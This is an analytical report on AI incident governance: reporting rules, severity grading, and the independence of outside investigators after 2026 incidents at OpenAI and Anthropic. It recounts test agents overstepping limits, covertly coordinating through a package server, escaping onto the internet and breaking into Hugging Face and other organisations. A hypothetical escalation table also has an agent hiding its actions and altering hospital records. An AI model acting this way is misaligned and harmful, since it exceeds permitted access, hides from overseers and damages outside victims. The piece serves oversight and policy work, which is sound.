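In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) of Apollo Research proposes a three-phase system that would give a government agency a much larger role. Ortega borrows from US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, because accidents in these fields can kill thousands of people within months.

1. Before releasing a frontier AI system, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the system can't help a technically skilled person without security training to find and exploit flaws in real software. An incident is then "any event which weakens a claim" in that case, even if nobody has been harmed.
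2. The developer notifies a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering the incident. If appropriate, the agency coordinates an emergency effort to contain it.
3. The agency investigates the cause, with extensive access to the system and to the developer's documents. It can then require every relevant developer, not just the one that had the incident, to improve its security.

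Ortega's definition is the most useful part of the proposal because it covers warning signs, whereas most reporting laws require a report only after serious harm. For example, OpenAI's responders found an unauthorized administrator account on July 5. If OpenAI had filed a national security case claiming that it could contain its models during tests, the discovery would have weakened that case. A report would have been due by July 6, five days before the models got into Hugging Face's systems.

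But the proposal as written would not have required that report, because it covers only systems that a developer has released, and most of the agents in July were copies of an unreleased model. Ortega acknowledges that developers could also write such cases for internal use, and the July incident is a strong argument for including internal use in the proposal.

The 24-hour deadline would have made less difference. OpenAI did not link its models to the intrusion at Hugging Face until a week after it ended. A report the next day would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, though an agency could still have helped find other victims.

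### Could an agency handle the reports?

No US agency has everything Ortega's plan requires. CISA can coordinate a response across many networks, but it lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and its specialists mostly know conventional intrusions. CAISI has expertise in AI models but no authority to direct an emergency. By comparison, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of Ortega's examples, keeps inspectors at nuclear plants and staffs an operations center around the clock.

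Even a well-staffed agency would depend on the developer for much of the containment. OpenAI did not find and shut down one remaining version of the models behind the attack until July 29, although it had built them and had access to all its own systems. Government officials would have been slower. They would be more useful coordinating companies that the developer does not control, which is closer to what CISA already does.

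The broad definition would also produce a lot of reports. If the figure in California's complaint is correct and the rules covered testing, OpenAI alone might have had to report more than 80 losses of control during tests. Some were presumably minor, so an agency would need staff who can read a model's transcripts and quickly identify the serious incidents. Without such staff, urgent reports could arrive within the 24-hour deadline and still go unread.

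### Does punishment discourage early contact?

A developer that calls an agency on the first day has to describe an incident it doesn't yet understand. If a regulator can use that description against it, the developer's lawyers may advise it to wait or say as little as possible. The lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed were already more wary of the FTC than of law enforcement.

Anthropic's visa disclosure is an imperfect example of the risk of reporting. Within a week of the company's report, the Force accused it of "fraudulent" use of government systems and the FTC demanded documents. But the FTC's investigation had begun earlier, and Anthropic had not reported early, since the first application dated from May. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the Force's warning that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", which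 could encourage a developer to report or make it more afraid to.

To reassure companies, the Force has since urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of those that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent.

Too much leniency would also cause problems. If reporting an incident excused the conduct behind it, a developer could test recklessly and then escape penalties by reporting promptly. Legal pressure also leads companies to disclose information they would not otherwise volunteer. The figure of 80 incidents, for example, appears to have emerged because of California's inquiry.

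A better approach is to protect what a company reports while still allowing regulators to investigate its conduct. The UK has done this by agreement. In 2023, the NCSC and the data protection regulator confirmed that the NCSC would not pass on information a company had shared in confidence without first seeking the company's consent. The regulator can still investigate, but it has to gather its own evidence.

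CIRCIA takes a similar approach in the United States. Once its rule is in force, federal and state governments generally won't be able to base enforcement action on information they have only because a company reported it to CISA, though they can still act on facts they learn elsewhere. A company that fails to report as required and gives CISA the information only under subpoena loses much of this protection, which gives it a reason to report before then.

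AI incidents that are not cyber incidents would need a similar law. The Force can ask federal agencies to be lenient, but it has no authority over state attorneys general such as Marshall and Bonta. If a developer asks the federal government for help, a state could still use what the developer said in a lawsuit against it.

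## How does severity decide who is called in?

A developer's own staff usually decide when to call a law firm, a security contractor or a government agency, based largely on the incident's severity level. An on-call engineer often sets the initial level with little evidence. If the engineer sets it too low, the developer may not contact outsiders until the damage is obvious.

### What goes into a severity level

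Actual harm is the most obvious factor, but it can take weeks to establish. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, grade harm on a five-level scale whose top two levels are "severe" and "catastrophic". The scale is part of a set of eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, and they tested the criteria on ten incidents. A developer grading its own incidents has to weigh much the same factors.

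Possible harm matters because a developer may see a danger before anyone sees damage. Gomez and colleagues would escalate three kinds of event immediately: a model helping someone with a weapon of mass destruction, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of a model. In such cases there may be little time to act, and perhaps no single organization can see both the cause and the harm. In July, for example, OpenAI could see what its models did to its own server but not what they did to Hugging Face's.

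Spread covers how many people, systems and countries are affected, and how often something happens. Gomez and colleagues estimate that one sexual deepfake might rate level 2 or 3, but users of the chatbot Grok were generating about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak. To account for such repetition, EU rules require financial companies to add up incidents that share a root cause. An AI developer could do the same with minor alerts that all concern one server.

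Gomez and colleagues judge reversibility by checking four things in turn: whether someone has contained the incident, whether the developer has regained control, whether the systems are back to their earlier state, and whether society can undo the effects. After the July incident, engineers could rebuild machines and replace stolen credentials, but they could not undo the copying of Hugging Face's private code.

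Harm to outsiders raises the severity level because the developer then no longer controls all the evidence or the repairs. It also cannot count on the victims to raise the alarm. When Anthropic contacted the organizations its models had broken into, neither of the two it could reach had noticed the break-in.

When the cause of an incident is uncertain, staff should usually set the severity level higher at first. An unexplained login may be a harmless mistake or an attacker who is still inside the system. Staff can easily lower the level an hour later, but they may not be able to recover evidence they failed to preserve.

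These factors can produce different rankings of the same incidents. In July, Anthropic considered the Claude Opus 4.7 case the most serious in its impact, because the model had reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In September, it rated the models' conduct on a scale from red to green and found Claude Mythos 5's the most worrying. A lawyer working out whom to notify would start with the Opus case, and an investigator studying the models' behavior with Mythos.

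Some harms hardly fit a severity scale because they have no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating such harms the way banks treat fraud losses, by setting a tolerable rate and escalating when it changes abnormally.

### What developers publish

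Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a full scale of incident levels in their accounts of the 2026 incidents. OpenAI mentions an existing "AI Safety Incident Response Plan" but does not describe its levels or say how staff formally graded the events of June and early July.

Anthropic's August 31 post describes a new monitor that watches for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reach the internet. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, but Anthropic does not specify whom that person must call next. In September the company promised clear criteria for what it will publish about its models' behavior and when, but those criteria may not determine when an outsider joins a response.

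OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses levels such as "high" and "critical" to grade how dangerous a model's abilities are, not how serious an incident is. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts had accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards that the framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, the company's first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. A written threshold is a weak constraint on a company if that company both wrote it and decides what it means.

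OpenAI is rewriting the framework because it no longer fits the company's systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Incident levels could cause similar disputes, and outsiders would be less likely to notice them if the levels were confidential.

Developers have some reason to keep their exact alert thresholds private, since an attacker who knew them could try to stay below them. But that is a poor reason to withhold which outsiders are called in at each severity level.

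### Four incidents compared

The table compares four incidents by the harm that the companies disclosed and the outsiders they mentioned.

| Incident | Disclosed harm | Outside specialists and authorities mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel breach, November 2025 | Names, email addresses and approximate locations of some OpenAI users; no passwords or chats | By OpenAI: none specifically. By Mixpanel: an unnamed forensics firm, security advisers and law enforcement |
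| TanStack attack on OpenAI, May 2026 | Some internal credentials; no evidence of access to user data | An unnamed forensics firm |
| Anthropic's test incidents, disclosed July and September 2026 | Break-ins at several organizations; malicious software installed on 15 systems; data copied and deleted | METR |
| Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | Production credentials, private code and some datasets taken; OpenAI's own research systems compromised | By OpenAI: outside counsel, CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research. By Hugging Face: unnamed forensic specialists and law enforcement |

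In the Mixpanel case, the supplier did most of the technical investigation. According to Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident*, the company detected a text-message phishing campaign on November 8. Its forensics firm advised on containing the attack and removing the intruder, and Mixpanel reviewed login and data-export records for the accounts involved.

OpenAI obtained and reviewed the stolen dataset, notified the people whose details were in it, and warned them about phishing. In December it clarified that those affected included a limited number of ChatGPT users, as well as customers who used its models through its developer platform. No model had done anything wrong, so OpenAI had no reason to hire an alignment researcher to study a model's behavior. That would have been true even if much more of the same data had been stolen, though OpenAI would then have needed more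 lawyers and more notices.

The TanStack attack reached OpenAI's own devices, so the company needed someone to examine them. Grafana Labs, a software company hit by the same attack, publicly involved more outsiders. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) names the security firm Mandiant, which Grafana engaged for an independent audit. Grafana had also received a ransom demand on May 16 and notified federal law enforcement. OpenAI mentioned neither a ransom demand nor the police. Both incidents started with the same malicious software, but Grafana also faced active extortion, which a forensics firm could not handle alone.

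A company's choice of specialists seems to depend more on the kind of incident than on its severity. Companies hired forensics firms when people had attacked them, and turned to METR when their own models had misbehaved. The Hugging Face incident, which involved both a misbehaving model and a real company's compromised systems, has the longest list of outside parties.

The UK AI Security Institute's test incident in July supports this explanation. It caused no known harm, so it would rank near the bottom on a scale based only on actual harm. Yet the institute planned an independent review by METR, because the troubling question was why the agents had acted against real people and organizations at all. The institute also worked with the software platform GitHub to remove what the agents had left there. The Cabinet Office, which oversees the institute, did not immediately tell The Record whether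 anyone had contacted law enforcement.

Severity probably affects how many kinds of outsiders join a response, but Anthropic's case only partly fits this pattern. Its models broke into several organizations, yet the company named no law firm, forensics firm or government agency in its July disclosure. It worked with Irregular, the partner that had built the tests, and notified the victims and the software registry where Mythos 5 had published its malicious package. Anthropic had the transcripts, so it may not have needed a forensics firm to identify the intruder, or it may have hired one without mentioning it.

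These few cases can suggest a pattern but not establish one. The companies chose what to disclose, and an outsider they did not mention may still have worked on the case. Three of the four incidents in the table involve OpenAI. The cases are also not independent, since OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its transcripts. The two incidents that involved METR became public in the same month, when developers were under unusual pressure to accept outside scrutiny. A similar incident a year earlier might have led to no independent review.

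### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI had at least three chances to recognize the problem before its models reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed cases of unauthorized internet access. On June 27, an alert led on-call responders to the hacking test. They worked out that agents were using the package tool Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but said nobody needed to stop the run.

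The responders had most of the important facts on June 27 but misjudged what they meant. The mistake is understandable, because in a test that asks models to hack things, dangerous behavior can look like the test working as planned. It also shows why an alert may need a higher severity level even when its cause is known. The responders knew the cause of this alert, but the behavior was still outside the limits of the test.

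OpenAI took the next warning more seriously. After finding the unauthorized administrator account on July 5, responders took Artifactory offline and rebuilt it. But the people leading that response did not know about the message board, even though other OpenAI staff had seen it in May and June. Tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8.

OpenAI appears to have treated the July 5 discovery mainly as a software security flaw. That would explain why JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, is the only outsider it reports contacting that week. JFrog could fix the flaw, but it was not in a position to explain why OpenAI's models had taken over the server. A company's internal severity grade can therefore determine which outsiders it calls in, as well as when.

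A rule for combining related incidents might have helped, because anyone who compared the events of May, June and July would have seen models repeatedly getting around restrictions through the same software. But such a rule works only if staff can find one another's reports. Similarly, Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that a trigger for escalation between countries is useless if the person applying it lacks the necessary data.

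It is hard to know whether outsiders would have prevented the break-in. A security contractor called on July 5 might not have found the next unknown flaw before the tests restarted. A root-cause investigator would have had a better opportunity than METR and Redwood Research, because OpenAI was still running the main model then. OpenAI had withdrawn that model by the time it reached an agreement with the two organizations, 32 days after the June alert. The most reliable precaution would have been to keep the tests off until someone could explain the models' behavior, and OpenAI could have kept them off without outside help.

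OpenAI has been slightly inconsistent about its responsibility for the delay. It conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but wrote in a blog post published the same day that they "should have". The outside investigators did not settle the matter because, according to Forlini, OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13, which excluded the decisions of June 27 and July 5.

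Severity grades also don't help when nobody detects the incident. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that the earliest incident disclosed in July had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it.

### OpenAI's new escalation rules

OpenAI's August plan relies less on one engineer's judgment. The company wants its automated monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity appears. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour.

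A second 30-minute limit starts when staff are paged. If they cannot conclusively show within that time that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody responds. If both limits are met, staff would pause a dangerous run within about an hour. On July 19, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests.

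More importantly, the new rule changes what staff have to prove. In June they let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. To do so under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, and the June alert was accurate. However, the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, so it depends on the monitoring system classifying them correctly. A responder who thinks hacking is normal in a hacking test could also dismiss a real alert as a false positive.

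OpenAI is developing severity-based triggers to make these judgments more consistent. The triggers will cover attempts to bypass boundaries, unauthorized coordination between agents or test runs, and attempts to bypass other companies' security controls. OpenAI staff had seen examples of the first two by June 27. Each severity level will have a set response, but the August plan did not list the levels or the responses.

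The plan also has no severity level at which OpenAI must hire outside counsel or a security contractor, invite an independent investigator or call an agency. Except where the law requires a report, OpenAI decides whether to involve them. OpenAI promised to identify which internal teams take part and who can pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart, but the only outside contact on that list is notifying affected parties "where appropriate".

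Some discretion is sensible, because calling in four outside organizations for every serious alert would waste their time and could expose confidential data. But OpenAI could require a named executive to consider each kind of outside party at each severity level and record why the company did or did not call one. An investigator could later check the decision.

### A worked escalation

Suppose a developer uses four severity levels: low, moderate, high and critical. One of its AI agents, which maintains software inside the company, starts behaving strangely on a Monday morning.

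| Time | New fact | Level | Party added | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | The agent used a password that nobody had given it | Low | None; security and alignment staff pause the agent | The known activity is internal and easy to reverse |
| Monday, 11 a.m. | The password also opened a system at a supplier that hosts hospital records | Moderate | The supplier and outside counsel | Another company must protect its systems, and counsel must preserve evidence and check notification duties |
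| Monday, 4 p.m. | Someone used the same password from an address that matches none of the agent's runs | High | Security contractor | An attacker may be involved and may still have access |
| Tuesday, 2 p.m. | The contractor traces that login to one of the supplier's own administrators, but transcripts show that the agent hid its actions in several earlier runs | High | Root-cause investigator | The model may behave this way elsewhere, and the developer doesn't know why |
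| Wednesday, 8 a.m. | The supplier discovers that the agent altered medication records at two hospitals | Critical | Government agencies | Patients may be in danger, and other hospitals may need a warning |

On Tuesday the severity level stays the same, but the kind of incident changes. The contractor has largely ruled out an attacker, and the evidence of concealment is a different problem that calls for someone who understands models. A developer using a simple severity scale might relax too early at this point.

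The developer was right to hire the contractor on Monday, even though there turned out to be no attacker. Nobody could have known that at 4 p.m., and waiting for certainty would have given a real intruder another day. The contractor's work also let the developer concentrate on the agent.

The early steps matter most. If the engineer on Monday morning had decided that borrowing a password was normal for a software agent and closed the alert, nobody would have checked the supplier's system. The hospitals might then have been the first outsiders to learn of the incident, when a nurse or pharmacist noticed a wrong dose. They would have called the supplier first, and the supplier would have had no reason to suspect an AI developer.

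## How independent is an investigator the developer has chosen?

An outside investigator can be independent of a developer in some ways and not in others. An unpaid investigator may still see only the records the developer picks out, and a well-paid firm may be free to publish whatever it finds. It helps to ask separately who chooses the investigator, who pays, who sets the scope, who controls access to the evidence, who can edit the report and who decides whether to publish it.

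If a report discloses the investigator's fee or a narrow scope, readers can discount its conclusions accordingly, but they can't adjust for evidence that the developer withheld or deleted, because they don't know what it was.

### METR and Redwood's terms at OpenAI

OpenAI itself chose METR and Redwood Research. Neither Hugging Face nor any public authority appears to have had a say. The two organizations wrote a single report rather than giving separate opinions.

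OpenAI paid no fee, in line with METR's usual policy, but it gave Wijk and colleagues the roughly $400,000 in computing credits they used. Nobody could take the credits as personal income, but OpenAI in effect supplied the investigators' main tool. METR also uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies in its other work. Its money comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

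OpenAI also set the scope. The official period ran from June 26 to July 13, which included the alert that responders dismissed on June 27 and the unauthorized account they found on July 5. But all seven questions were about the models and the test, not the staff's decisions, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators reviewed dated from July 7 or later. The question OpenAI requested, about the test's design, was useful to anyone else running ExploitGym, but the answer also shifted some of the responsibility to the people who designed the test. Training, which was OpenAI's responsibility alone, was out of scope.

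OpenAI was more generous with access. It left the transcripts unredacted, allowed unusually heavy use of its models for the analysis, and agreed to the extra visits. But its staff compiled the data, and it did not provide access to the main model.

The agreement gave OpenAI a redaction right, meaning it could remove any information from the outside investigator's public report that was not already public. The agreement also limited that report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The authors paraphrased some of the others, labeling them as such. This limit affects the findings on motive most, because they can depend on a model's exact words, and a paraphrase already includes the investigator's interpretation.

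OpenAI's comments went beyond redactions, and in response the authors corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. A company's influence on emphasis is especially hard to detect, because a report can still include every fact after the most alarming one has been moved to a later page.

The authors secured some protection by getting OpenAI to agree at the outset that they could describe the scope and terms of their work. They also state that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust the authors' judgment of what was important, but METR's reputation would be badly damaged if the statement were found to be false.

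METR and Redwood published under their own names. OpenAI had used their work in its own report, which they had not seen. OpenAI could therefore take account of their findings in advance, but they could not respond to OpenAI's.

### The case against calling it independent

The critics' best evidence is a footnote in the report. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future, and that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims but don't identify the judgment calls, so readers can't tell how much those calls changed the report.

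OpenAI could have had this effect without threatening anyone. METR's work depends on access, which a developer can end by not inviting METR next time. Forensic firms that rely on lawyers for referrals have a similar problem, although their reward is money. An honest investigator may give way on small points to keep the chance of investigating something worse later, and these concessions can add up.

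Critics also argue that no other industry would call such an arrangement independent. OpenAI chose the investigators, set the limits on their work, supplied the evidence and could delete passages, yet it could present the result as independent scrutiny. This criticism can hold even if the investigators did nothing wrong, and some of the harshest critics praised their work and blamed OpenAI for the terms.

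Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues more broadly that it is not. METR has disclosed that some staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center, Constellation, which hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw, and suspects that METR would fail the same standard. Gyges also considers METR understaffed and notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

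Gyges was responding to a September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared outside evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison is misleading on the most important point, because a bank supervisor's authority comes from the law, so the bank can't dismiss the supervisor for asking unwelcome questions.

METR has been more modest about its role than some of the companies it works with. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". Some of Gyges' criticism therefore applies better to companies that cite METR's involvement as proof of good conduct.

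### METR's defense

Wijk and colleagues argue that it is very valuable to bring in independent researchers early, and that OpenAI set an excellent precedent. No law required OpenAI to admit the investigators. If they had insisted on ideal terms and OpenAI had refused, the public would have had only OpenAI's explanation of its models' behavior, and that explanation was wrong about the motive. The investigators corrected it, which is good evidence that the terms did not limit them to repeating the company's account.

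Cotra, one of the three investigators, has since argued that publishing evidence is especially important when the investigator depends on the company. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that outsiders should be able to read the evidence and disagree, rather than having to trust an evaluator's judgment on difficult scientific questions. Publication would also make it easier to see which evaluators are competent and harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

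Cotra concedes that redactions and limited time prevent complete openness. The Hugging Face report explained its methods but omitted the investigators' prompts and code. She still thinks a careful reader can interpret the incident about as well as she can, which seems too generous because readers have thirty excerpts and she had over a thousand transcripts. Readers do have enough detail to question the report's main claims, and many have done so.

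The defense is convincing for July, when the realistic alternative was no outside investigation. It is a weaker argument for keeping the same terms, because a developer that knows investigators will accept almost any access has little reason to offer more.

Despite worries, the August report has evidently not ended METR's relationship with OpenAI so far, though a harsher report might have. METR's *Updates* page lists an October 22 report on OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. A METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system and found a number of new vulnerabilities.

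### How the terms have changed

METR's terms vary between jobs, even with the same company. On September 1, METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, taken from Anthropic's own document about the model. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the final text. The assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one employee.

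METR has since set out its terms more formally. Under an approach it published on October 14, it could disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction right in a later assessment, and whether any finding depended significantly on what Anthropic removed. A company could then no longer make a heavily cut report look complete, although readers still wouldn't see the missing evidence.

The day after METR published that approach, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its results, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

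Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. It is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Using several evaluators could make Anthropic less dependent on METR's judgment, but it still selects them all. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the condition on shares more clearly than the one on operational dependence, because it needs Anthropic's data, models and free tokens to do the work.

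Under its September agreement with Anthropic, METR gets more time and a wider scope for incident investigations than OpenAI allowed. But METR's November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research showed that a wider scope doesn't guarantee a fuller public report.

That assessment tested similar terms on a much larger scale, though it was not an incident investigation. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That comes to almost 140 working days, compared with the 18 in total that the three investigators at OpenAI spent on site. METR again took no payment but accepted free tokens.

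METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

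Anthropic's reason is serious, because if the evidence would speed up its competitors, publishing it could worsen the risk that METR was studying. But METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers most need to see evidence when its meaning is unclear, and by Cotra's standard they were poorly placed to judge whether METR had interpreted it well.

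METR nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two in the public version, but conceded in the private one that it might plausibly be higher. Only someone with access to both versions could have pointed out this difference.

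### What Cruise's hired investigators found

The July investigation shows one way to divide control between a company and an investigator. The table compares it with an investigation that the driverless taxi company Cruise commissioned and with two US government boards.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Quinn Emanuel and Exponent at Cruise | National Transportation Safety Board | Cyber Safety Review Board |
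|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the investigator | OpenAI | Cruise | Congress, by law | Department of Homeland Security |
| Who paid | Donors, with free credits from OpenAI | Cruise | Taxpayers | Taxpayers |
| Who set the scope | OpenAI | Cruise | The board | The government and the board |
| How it got evidence | OpenAI agreed to share it | Cruise agreed to share it | Subpoenas, if companies refused | Companies agreed to share it |
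| Who could cut material | OpenAI | Cruise | The board | The government |
| Who published | METR and Redwood | Cruise | The board | The government |

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. At meetings the next day, Cruise staff played a video for regulators but did not tell them about the dragging. A poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing that part of the video. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

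Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had dealt with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise published their reports in January 2024. Exponent found that the car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed still.

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 200,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It blamed poor leadership, errors of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the first meeting with officials on October 3. But the firm did not find that Cruise's leaders or employees had intended to mislead the authorities. They had planned to show the video rather than describe the dragging themselves.

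Cruise later paid about $2.1 million in three penalties for incomplete or false accounts. California's utilities commission fined it $112,500 in June 2024, and the federal road safety agency imposed a $1.5 million penalty that September. In November, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's more lenient finding on intent. The firm may have judged fairly on the evidence it had, and prosecutors were concerned with a specific written report. But a law firm owes loyalty to its client, and a harsh finding on intent could have hurt Cruise more than any other. Such a firm's criticisms of its client therefore deserve more weight than its reassurances.

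By the usual measures, Quinn Emanuel was less independent than METR, because Cruise paid it and controlled publication. Yet it investigated how Cruise's own people had behaved, while OpenAI kept the behavior of its people out of scope. OpenAI could have asked an outside firm to investigate how its people behaved in making the decisions of June 27 and July 5. Perhaps its lawyers did, but the public will not know unless OpenAI gives up any privilege over the findings and publishes them.

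### Boards that the company does not choose

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft crashes and other serious transport accidents in the United States. It can inspect wreckage, demand records and issue subpoenas. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticize the department as well as companies. It can't fine anyone or force them to adopt its recommendations.

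The National Transportation Safety Board needs help from the companies it investigates, because an aircraft's manufacturer knows the aircraft best. It therefore makes them "parties" to the investigation. Their engineers help gather facts and can propose conclusions, but the board's own staff do the analysis and control the report. A party may not send lawyers to represent it.

Unlike METR, the NTSB can also remove a company from the investigation. In 2018, it ended Tesla's party status in an inquiry into a fatal crash because Tesla had released information about the crash before the board had checked it. The board could still compel Tesla to provide evidence.

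Federal law bars parties in a damages lawsuit from using the board's conclusions about an accident as evidence, though they can use many of the underlying facts. Lawyers therefore have less reason to obstruct the investigation than when a plaintiff might obtain a root-cause report. Schwarcz and colleagues' proposal for cyber incidents relies on a similar exchange.

The NTSB often takes a year or more to publish its conclusions, and by then an AI developer may have replaced the model several times. An accident board for AI would therefore have to publish early findings and revise them. It would also need an equivalent of keeping the wreckage, such as the power to make a developer preserve a working copy of the model in a secure place for supervised tests.

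The Cyber Safety Review Board shows how fragile a review board can be. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 under a presidential order, with members from government and the security industry. It could not subpoena companies, so it relied on their cooperation. Even so, the board reported in 2024 that a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

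Microsoft had published a likely explanation of how the attackers obtained a crucial key, and later told the board that it was inaccurate. Microsoft corrected the public post only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. As an outsider with no redaction agreement to negotiate, the board could include this in its report.

In January 2025, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, which was reviewing a major Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. Congress had not written the board into law, so the new administration could dismiss its members without congressional approval. The board had been independent of Microsoft but not of the government. An AI board set up the same way might hesitate to criticize a developer that the administration favored, or an agency that had helped to cause an incident.

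### Investigators who took part in the incident

Even an investigator the developer did not choose can have a stake in the findings. The UK AI Security Institute studied Mythos 5's attacks in a test the institute had set up, and Irregular helped Anthropic respond to break-ins during tests that Irregular had built. Either organisation would look better if the findings blamed the model rather than its test.

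Excluding the people who built a test would be a mistake, because they know which settings were unusual and what the records mean. As in the NTSB's party system, they should supply records, answer questions and help recreate the test, while someone else decides how much the test contributed to the incident. The institute's replay study is valuable evidence about the model, but investigators should not rely on it alone to decide how much blame belongs to the institute.

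The institute planned to have METR review its incident independently, but METR lists the institute as a partner and financial supporter. Although METR does not take money from AI companies, a government body that runs AI tests can have just as much reason to want a favorable report. METR's policy is to disclose conflicts of interest that it cannot remove, so its review should describe this one and preferably state how much money the institute gave.

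METR could also be in the institute's position, because it runs AI agents in its own tests. In an August 31 security update, METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations, and promised more detail. If a later search found a case, METR would need another organization to investigate it.

### Proposals for compulsory investigation

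A developer that cooperates voluntarily can stop at any time. Altman declined to testify at a September 30 Senate hearing on the July incident, according to the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley (quoted in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Liu, 2026). METR's president did testify (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter, 2026). But METR could speak only about what OpenAI had let METR's investigators see, so its testimony could not replace OpenAI's.

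Congress could investigate using its existing powers. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, a Brennan Center for Justice brief, Toh (2026) calls for Congress to examine systemic failures in a way that could lead to meaningful regulation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts Anthropic's November redactions as a condition of getting any report, but supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the redacted material.

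A committee subpoena would be the quickest remedy, since it needs no new law. It would also let officials read sensitive evidence without revealing it to competitors. But committee members have political aims, and few committees employ people who can interpret a model's transcripts. Committees would probably need to borrow experts, possibly from the same organizations that developers already use.

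Lawsuits can force disclosure too. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. Liu reports that OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". If the case goes ahead, the group could demand internal records that METR never saw. But its lawyers would look for evidence that helped them win, which is a narrower aim than explaining the incident.

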